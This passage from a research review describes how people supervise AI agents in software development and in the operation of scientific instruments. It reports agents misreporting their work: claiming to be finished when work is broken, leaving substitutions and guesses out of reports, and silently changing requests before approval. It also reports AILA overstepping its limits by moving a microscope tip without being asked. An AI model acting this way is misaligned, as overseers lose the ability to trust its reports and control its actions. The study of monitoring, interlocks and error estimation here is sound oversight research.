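Usage records don't show what people do between clicks, so researchers have to observe or ask. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each in *The Work Behind Delegation*. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers compared these diagrams with Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control, which they call plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

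They ended up with seven stages. The initial teaching became part of planning, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. Developers then monitored the agent or waited for it, and reviewed the result. If something was wrong, they instructed the agent again or fixed it by hand. Some finished by updating the files that guide the agent in later tasks, which then held part of what Sheridan's supervisor would have learned.

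The original five stages do not include waiting. One developer used the waiting time to plan and assign another task, and another did other work or watched YouTube. Reviewing finished work also became a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had included it in monitoring. Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit discussions. In an initial random sample of 30, they marked 366 passages about review but only 73 about monitoring a running agent. These counts do not measure time spent, and the researchers had picked the discussions richest in such material. Still, the result agrees with Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers, who rarely watched their agents.

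Supervisory control therefore describes this work fairly well once waiting and review are added as separate stages. The fit may look slightly better than it is, because the developers saw Sheridan's stages before drawing their diagrams. Park and colleagues did not measure which ways of supervising catch more errors.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports closer supervision, based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers planned carefully, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and did not let them run completely on their own, but they did not always read the code.

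When developers do review finished work, they take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four: judging the work by the agent's plan, relying on tests, skimming, and trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer looked at the plan and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Developers seem to scrutinize plans more closely, but an agent can carry out a sound plan badly. For example, it may sensibly plan to exclude corrupted files and then exclude good ones.

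The fourth shortcut can be hard to recognise. A developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them. A manager who measured diligence by how much code people read would have given this review the highest rating.

Developers also checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that became part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

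Some developers pass part of the checking to other agents. One described starting a review only after agents had removed the obvious mistakes. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, the person will catch a smaller share of them even if they pay just as much attention, though fewer errors may remain overall. Another developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent to keep a "map in my head", a precaution against the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

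### Tests and version history

Developers can reasonably take some of these shortcuts because software is easy to check. An automated test may take an hour to write, but rerunning it takes seconds and no attention. A version history stores earlier states of the files and shows which lines changed, so a reviewer can read 30 new lines instead of all 3,000 and restore the old version if the new lines are wrong.

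In the earlier inequality, tests and line comparisons lower *k*, the effort a check takes. Being able to undo a change lowers *C*, the harm from letting an error through, as long as someone eventually notices the error. When both are low, it makes sense to let an agent act first and check its work afterwards. Auto mode applies this reasoning by skipping the automatic check for edits to files inside the user's project because, as Anthropic explains, people can review those edits through version control.

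A check that takes little effort still has to catch errors. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured what was wanted. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both and let faulty code pass. Only 38% of the developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

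Some laboratory work is software and can use the same tools. The safety specialist's instrument scripts at Argonne could have tests and a version history. Data analysis code could too, and scientists could test it on artificial data with known answers.

Much other work can't be checked or undone in the way code can. Nobody can write a test that compares an image of an unfamiliar sample with the correct one, because the correct image isn't known in advance. Comparing two versions of a literature summary doesn't reveal a paper missing from both. Physical steps are harder still to undo, because restoring yesterday's script doesn't bring back a sample that an instrument has used up.

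Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the Anthropic study and the overwhelming majority of Claude Code sessions. The researchers caution that the shift from approving actions to supervising them may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. The usage records therefore describe the field where it is easiest to justify letting an agent run and stepping in later.

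### What agents leave out of their reports

When a run is too long to inspect, people tend to check the agent's report instead. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues skimmed the agent's closing summary and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

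An agent's report can also mislead by omitting guesses the agent made. One developer told Park and colleagues that an agent fills gaps in the plan by guessing, and that the developer sees these guesses only when reviewing the result.

OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That count alone doesn't show how often either model left a problem out of its report.

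An omission is harder to catch than a false statement for someone who reads only the agent's report. Suppose an agent can't find the calibration file for a spectrum, uses last month's file instead and reports the peak positions without mentioning the substitution. A scientist could check every sentence in the report against the agent's output and find nothing wrong, but she would need to know about the substitution to judge whether the peak positions are reliable.

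A laboratory could instruct its agents to list in every report the files they failed to open and the steps they skipped. An empty list would be ambiguous, since the agent might have omitted a failure or a skipped step. A program that extracts failed commands from the log would not depend on the agent's account, but it would miss cases where the agent substituted something and the command ran without an error.

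Agents can also report problems while they work. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Anthropic, 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access. These records can't show how often it guessed when it should have asked. A laboratory could measure that by removing a required file, running the agent several times, and counting the reports that mention the missing file.

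## Case reports of agents that run scientific instruments

A coding agent's mistakes are often easy to undo, but an agent that runs a scientific instrument can damage a microscope tip or interrupt an accelerator beam, which is harder to reverse. Since 2024, several laboratories have published accounts of language models that run such equipment. These accounts describe in detail who sets the goal, what a person approves and which actions the hardware blocks, but most contain much less about errors.

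### Commands that a person confirms

*VISION* (Mathur, Yager and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a station where scientists study samples with intense X-rays from a particle accelerator. The scientist types or speaks a request, such as to measure a sample for one second in every ten. One language model classifies the request as measurement or analysis, and another turns it into Python code. The code goes to the beamline's control software only after the scientist edits or confirms it. A database records the request, the output and what each model did.

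VISION's models run in a fixed order, so Mathur and colleagues call it an assistant and reserve "agent" for systems whose parts interact repeatedly and adapt. VISION is close to a copilot for an instrument because the scientist accepts or rejects each command.

The confirmation step had many errors to catch. In a test with 120 short requests, the model that wrote VISION's measurement commands got 27 wrong, an accuracy of 77.5%. The best model tested reached 83.3%. The researchers had refined the system's instructions using these same requests, so accuracy might have been lower on new ones.

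Mathur and colleagues do not report how many wrong commands users confirmed, and a log of users' edits would include only the errors they caught. A beamline scientist can easily read a line of Python, but VISION's builders also want to help researchers who would otherwise need a developer, and some of those researchers may not be able to judge the code they confirm.

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an agent called the Accelerator Assistant works on the accelerator at the Advanced Light Source, which supplies X-rays to more than 40 beamlines. Losing the beam typically stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one experiment on undulators, the rows of magnets that make the electron beam give off X-rays. A user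 asked the agent to find the range of gaps each undulator had used over three days, then move each one through that range and back while measuring the height of the beam. The user specified 30 gap settings, a five-second wait after each change and five measurements at each setting.

The agent made a complete plan before acting. It converted "last three days" into dates, found the relevant control channels, retrieved archived data and calculated the ranges. It then wrote a script to move the undulators and plotted the results. The facility requires an operator to approve any step that changes an accelerator setting, but not steps that only read data. Every run leaves logs, results and a notebook of the code. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the scan took about an hour. As the physicists had expected, the plots showed no significant hysteresis, which means that the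 beam size did not depend on whether the gap was opening or closing.

An operator who reads the script could stop it from moving the wrong magnet, but a wrong measurement would be harder to catch. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, and the agent searches a list of about 10,000 important ones. If it had picked a beam-size channel that did not respond to the undulators, the scan would have been safe, and the plot would still have shown no hysteresis, whether or not there was any. The user had named the beamline for the measurement, which made this mistake less likely. Hellert and colleagues report no errors at the approval step or afterwards.

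The level of automation is also adjustable, as with coding agents. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework behind the Accelerator Assistant. Operators can type a short command during a session to turn on plan review or change which steps need approval.

### Requests that change before approval

An approval step also depends on the agent presenting what the user asked for. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) tested this with an agent that sets up particle-physics simulations rather than running an instrument. All 62 valid requests reached approval, but five did so with the requested physics changed.

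The researchers also gave the agent 96 requests that should not have led to a runnable simulation, for example because they were contradictory or named an invalid particle. The agent stopped 39 of them, and the other 57 reached the approval stage in modified form. The more common problem was that the agent had silently dropped part of the request, filled in a default or reinterpreted it. None of the unsafe code in the test requests reached that stage.

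A person approving one of these 57 simulations might find nothing wrong with it, because its only fault is that it differs from the request. Showing the request beside the simulation would help. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers likewise refused more unsafe actions when the prompt included the user's original rule and a full log.

### Interlocks and automatic tests

An interlock is a mechanism that blocks an unsafe action no matter who orders it. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* how Argonne's Advanced Photon Source uses interlocks with agents. They advise treating an agent "as a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Because a model may misapply an instruction in its prompt, they recommend setting limits on movement, speed and exposure in the equipment's firmware or control software.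 A request outside those limits then fails before it reaches the hardware.

One of their tools, BAIT MCP, connects agents to a beamline through a queue. An agent can read a motor's position at any time, but moving the motor requires the single slot that also runs experiments. If a scan is in progress, the queue rejects the command, whether or not anyone is watching.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the queue can't block commands that bypass it, such as those from a second program or from an operator moving a motor by hand. BAIT MCP also has no approval step. Its designers left approval to the software that runs the agent, because the operator works there. If that software has no approval step either, the agent will move hardware without review. The same tool can therefore be at level 5 or level 7, depending on the software connected to it.

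An interlock can't check whether an agent has chosen the right feature to scan. In one session at an Argonne X-ray microscope, the user had overview images of a device with a diagonal boundary across it, and asked for a detailed scan around the boundary's centre. The agent fitted the line *y* = −2045 − 0.58*x* to the boundary, placed the centre at (1000, −2624) and sent one scan command. The arithmetic is easy to verify, since −2045 − 0.58 × 1000 = −2625, which agrees within rounding. But if the agent had fitted the line to a scratch, the arithmetic would still have been correct and the coordinates could still have been within the permitted range. Marking the chosen point on the overview image would let the user spot that mistake in a second or two.

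An interlock rules out some kinds of damage, which lowers *C*, the harm from an uncaught error in the earlier inequality for when a check is worthwhile. It does not make anyone more likely to notice a scan of the wrong place. A log of refused commands could still be useful data, because it provides a count of some of the agent's errors without relying on anyone's attention.

The staff who run Argonne's accelerator use Osprey too, mostly to read and analyse data. Where they allow an agent to change settings, the software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and limits. In one investigation, an agent searched for the source of an unwanted 60 Hz motion in the beam and found a power supply with a much stronger 60 Hz signal than its neighbours. Staff have scheduled that supply for inspection. The inspection could show that the agent's diagnosis was wrong, but staff would also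 have to inspect some of the supplies it passed to learn whether it overlooked another faulty one.

Unlike interlocks, automatic tests can check whether an agent's work achieves its purpose. In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (Hellert, 2026), an agent wrote code for starting up a new accelerator ring, tested it in a simulation and used the results to improve it. The agent substantially improved a working procedure designed by experts, and could also build one from a minimal starting point. It produced 16 algorithms with different trade-offs between capturing the beam quickly and correcting simulated faults.

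The simulation scored the attempts, so nobody had to read each version to see whether it worked, and a failed attempt damaged nothing. But an algorithm could score well by relying on a feature of the simulation that the real ring lacks. Automatic tests can also pass for the wrong reason. Du and colleagues warn that an empty error log does not show that a system is healthy, because the software that collects the errors may have stopped working.

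### A microscope with no approval step

*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest record of an instrument agent's errors. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by scanning a fine tip across it. The tip sits on a tiny arm called a cantilever, and a careless movement can damage it. The researchers, most of them at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, built an agent called AILA. A user gives AILA a goal, such as measuring the friction of a graphite surface, and it writes Python code, operates the microscope and analyses the images.

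Mandal and colleagues considered having a person review risky actions, but decided against it because waiting for people would slow the system down. Instead, they withheld documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, from the agent and instructed it to write code only from the documentation it had. This makes dangerous commands less likely but, unlike an interlock, doesn't block them.

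Mandal and colleagues gave AILA 100 tasks and ran each three times. With GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, 29% of the 300 runs contained an error. In most of these, the agent failed to produce working code (21.7% of runs). In 17 runs (5.7%), it did not follow its instructions. In one run, the user had asked it only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. In another, it had to take an image and calculate friction, but it carried out additional actions. They call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and note that the final result was sometimes correct anyway.

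If a script failed, AILA's agent received the error message and tried again, up to 20 times. This automatic check for faulty code can't detect sleepwalking, because a script that does more than the user asked may run without any error. The missing documentation would not have prevented the tip movements either, since controlling the tip was one of the permitted operations. An approval step might have worked, because a person who had asked only for a new cantilever and read the script could reasonably wonder why it moved the tip.

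The researchers found the errors by checking AILA's log files and the microscope's own software after the runs, and several people verified the results. These checks made the error count possible, but the study is a poor guide to ordinary monitoring because few users would examine every run several times. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The automatic check would still miss sleepwalking by a better agent, though, even if it happened less often.

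### The A-Lab's disputed materials

Berkeley's A-Lab uses robots to make inorganic powders. Its recipes come from models trained on the text of research papers, but other software plans further attempts and interprets the results, so the system is only partly a language-model agent.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab works. Researchers gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. For each one, the software proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, ground the product into a powder and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on the crystals in the sample. Machine-learning models identified the compounds from the pattern. A second program checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals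 until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up no more than half of the product, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

*Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* recounts the original claim that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London disputed this in a critique that first appeared on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the A-Lab paper, and was published in March as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had assumed ordered crystals, in which each kind of atom has its own set of positions. According to Leeman and colleagues, most of the A-Lab's "new" materials were likely to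 be known disordered versions, in which different atoms share the same positions more or less at random. They also questioned the reliability of the automated Rietveld refinement, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes.

The A-Lab team answered almost two years later in Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*. They wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

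In the amended paper, Szymanski and colleagues defend their approach to disorder. They explain that the database of predictions can represent only ordered crystals, so they count a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target.

The critics were right about the most important public claim, since the corrected paper no longer presents the compounds as new to science. The A-Lab's identifications held up better. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, although the A-Lab team carried it out. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of success. About five of the 41 original successes fail or remain doubtful if the A-Lab only had to make its target in some form, and about 27 do if it had to make a new material. A laboratory that wants to measure what share of errors its staff catch would first have to decide which definition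 to use.

The critics disputed the analysis of what the powders were, and their objections would have applied equally if a person had mixed and heated the ingredients by hand. But the analysis also determined the next action, because the software stopped trying other recipes once it identified a product as the target. A false success would therefore have ended the search too early.

People also contributed to the failure. They, not the robots, wrote that the compounds were novel. Neither they nor the journal's peer reviewers stopped the claim, which outside specialists later challenged.

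The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. If an expert needed half an hour to check each pattern by hand, checking them all would have taken more than ten hours a day. At that rate, checking only the 41 claimed successes would have taken about 20 hours in total, which seems modest for results intended for publication. Finding out whether each compound was already known would have taken additional time.

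Not everyone who read the original claim saw the correction. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, repeats the figure of 41 new compounds.

### Levels of automation and where errors came to light

The table rates these systems in the same way as the tools in the Argonne staff study, based on their published descriptions.

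| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISION | Low: the user requests each measurement | Low: the user requests each analysis | Level 4: one suggested command | Level 5: it runs if the user confirms | A test with known answers; no count from use |
| Accelerator Assistant | High | High | Level 4: one suggested script | Level 5 for changes to the machine | None reported |
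| Argonne X-ray microscope agent | High | High | Level 4 or 7, depending on the approval setting | Level 5 or 7, depending on the approval setting | No count published |
| AILA | High | High | Level 7 | Level 7 | Failed scripts by an automatic check, the rest by researchers afterwards |
| A-Lab | High | High | Level 7: it picks the recipes | Level 7 | Outside chemists, then the A-Lab team's own re-analysis |

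In AILA and the A-Lab, the two systems that clearly reach level 7, people discovered the errors only after the agent had acted. This fits the framework but supports it only weakly, because AILA's builders and the A-Lab's critics examined those systems unusually closely. The systems with approval steps may have made just as many errors that nobody noticed. None of the reports includes the number of commands people refused or the number of wrong ones they let through.

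The A-Lab case fits poorly with the prediction that monitoring gets worse once a machine starts choosing actions. The A-Lab did choose actions, but the disputed errors were in identifying compounds, which is an earlier stage. A version that only analysed diffraction patterns and left every recipe to a chemist could have made the same errors.

The effort needed to check for an error fits the cases somewhat better. A program can easily detect a failed script, and AILA's did. A person had to compare the log with the request to find an unrequested tip movement. Only specialists identified the disordered crystal, and that error lasted longest. However, nobody measured the effort of checking in advance, and five cases that became known for different reasons can't show how often either explanation holds.

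### Errors that nobody found

A report by a system's builders can show that the system is able to do a task, but rarely how often it fails. The Accelerator Assistant paper describes one experiment in detail. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single run without errors rules out only failure rates above 95%, and even that assumes no errors went unnoticed.

Builders are also unusual users because they know which requests their system handles badly and can read its code and logs. A visiting scientist with three days of beam time has neither advantage. Builders may also prefer to publish successes, although Mandal and colleagues published their agent's failures in detail, and Du and colleagues explained how their own safeguard could fail.

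Researchers can estimate how many errors nobody found by having two people review the same runs independently. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the 12 errors on the first reviewer's list, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there were about 20 in total. Together the reviewers found 16, so about four remain. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

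The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because both reviewers will miss the same ones. At the A-Lab, for example, two reviewers who compared the diffraction patterns only with ordered structures could have agreed almost perfectly and still missed that the crystals were disordered. At least one reviewer would need a different method, such as searching for known disordered compounds with the same elements.
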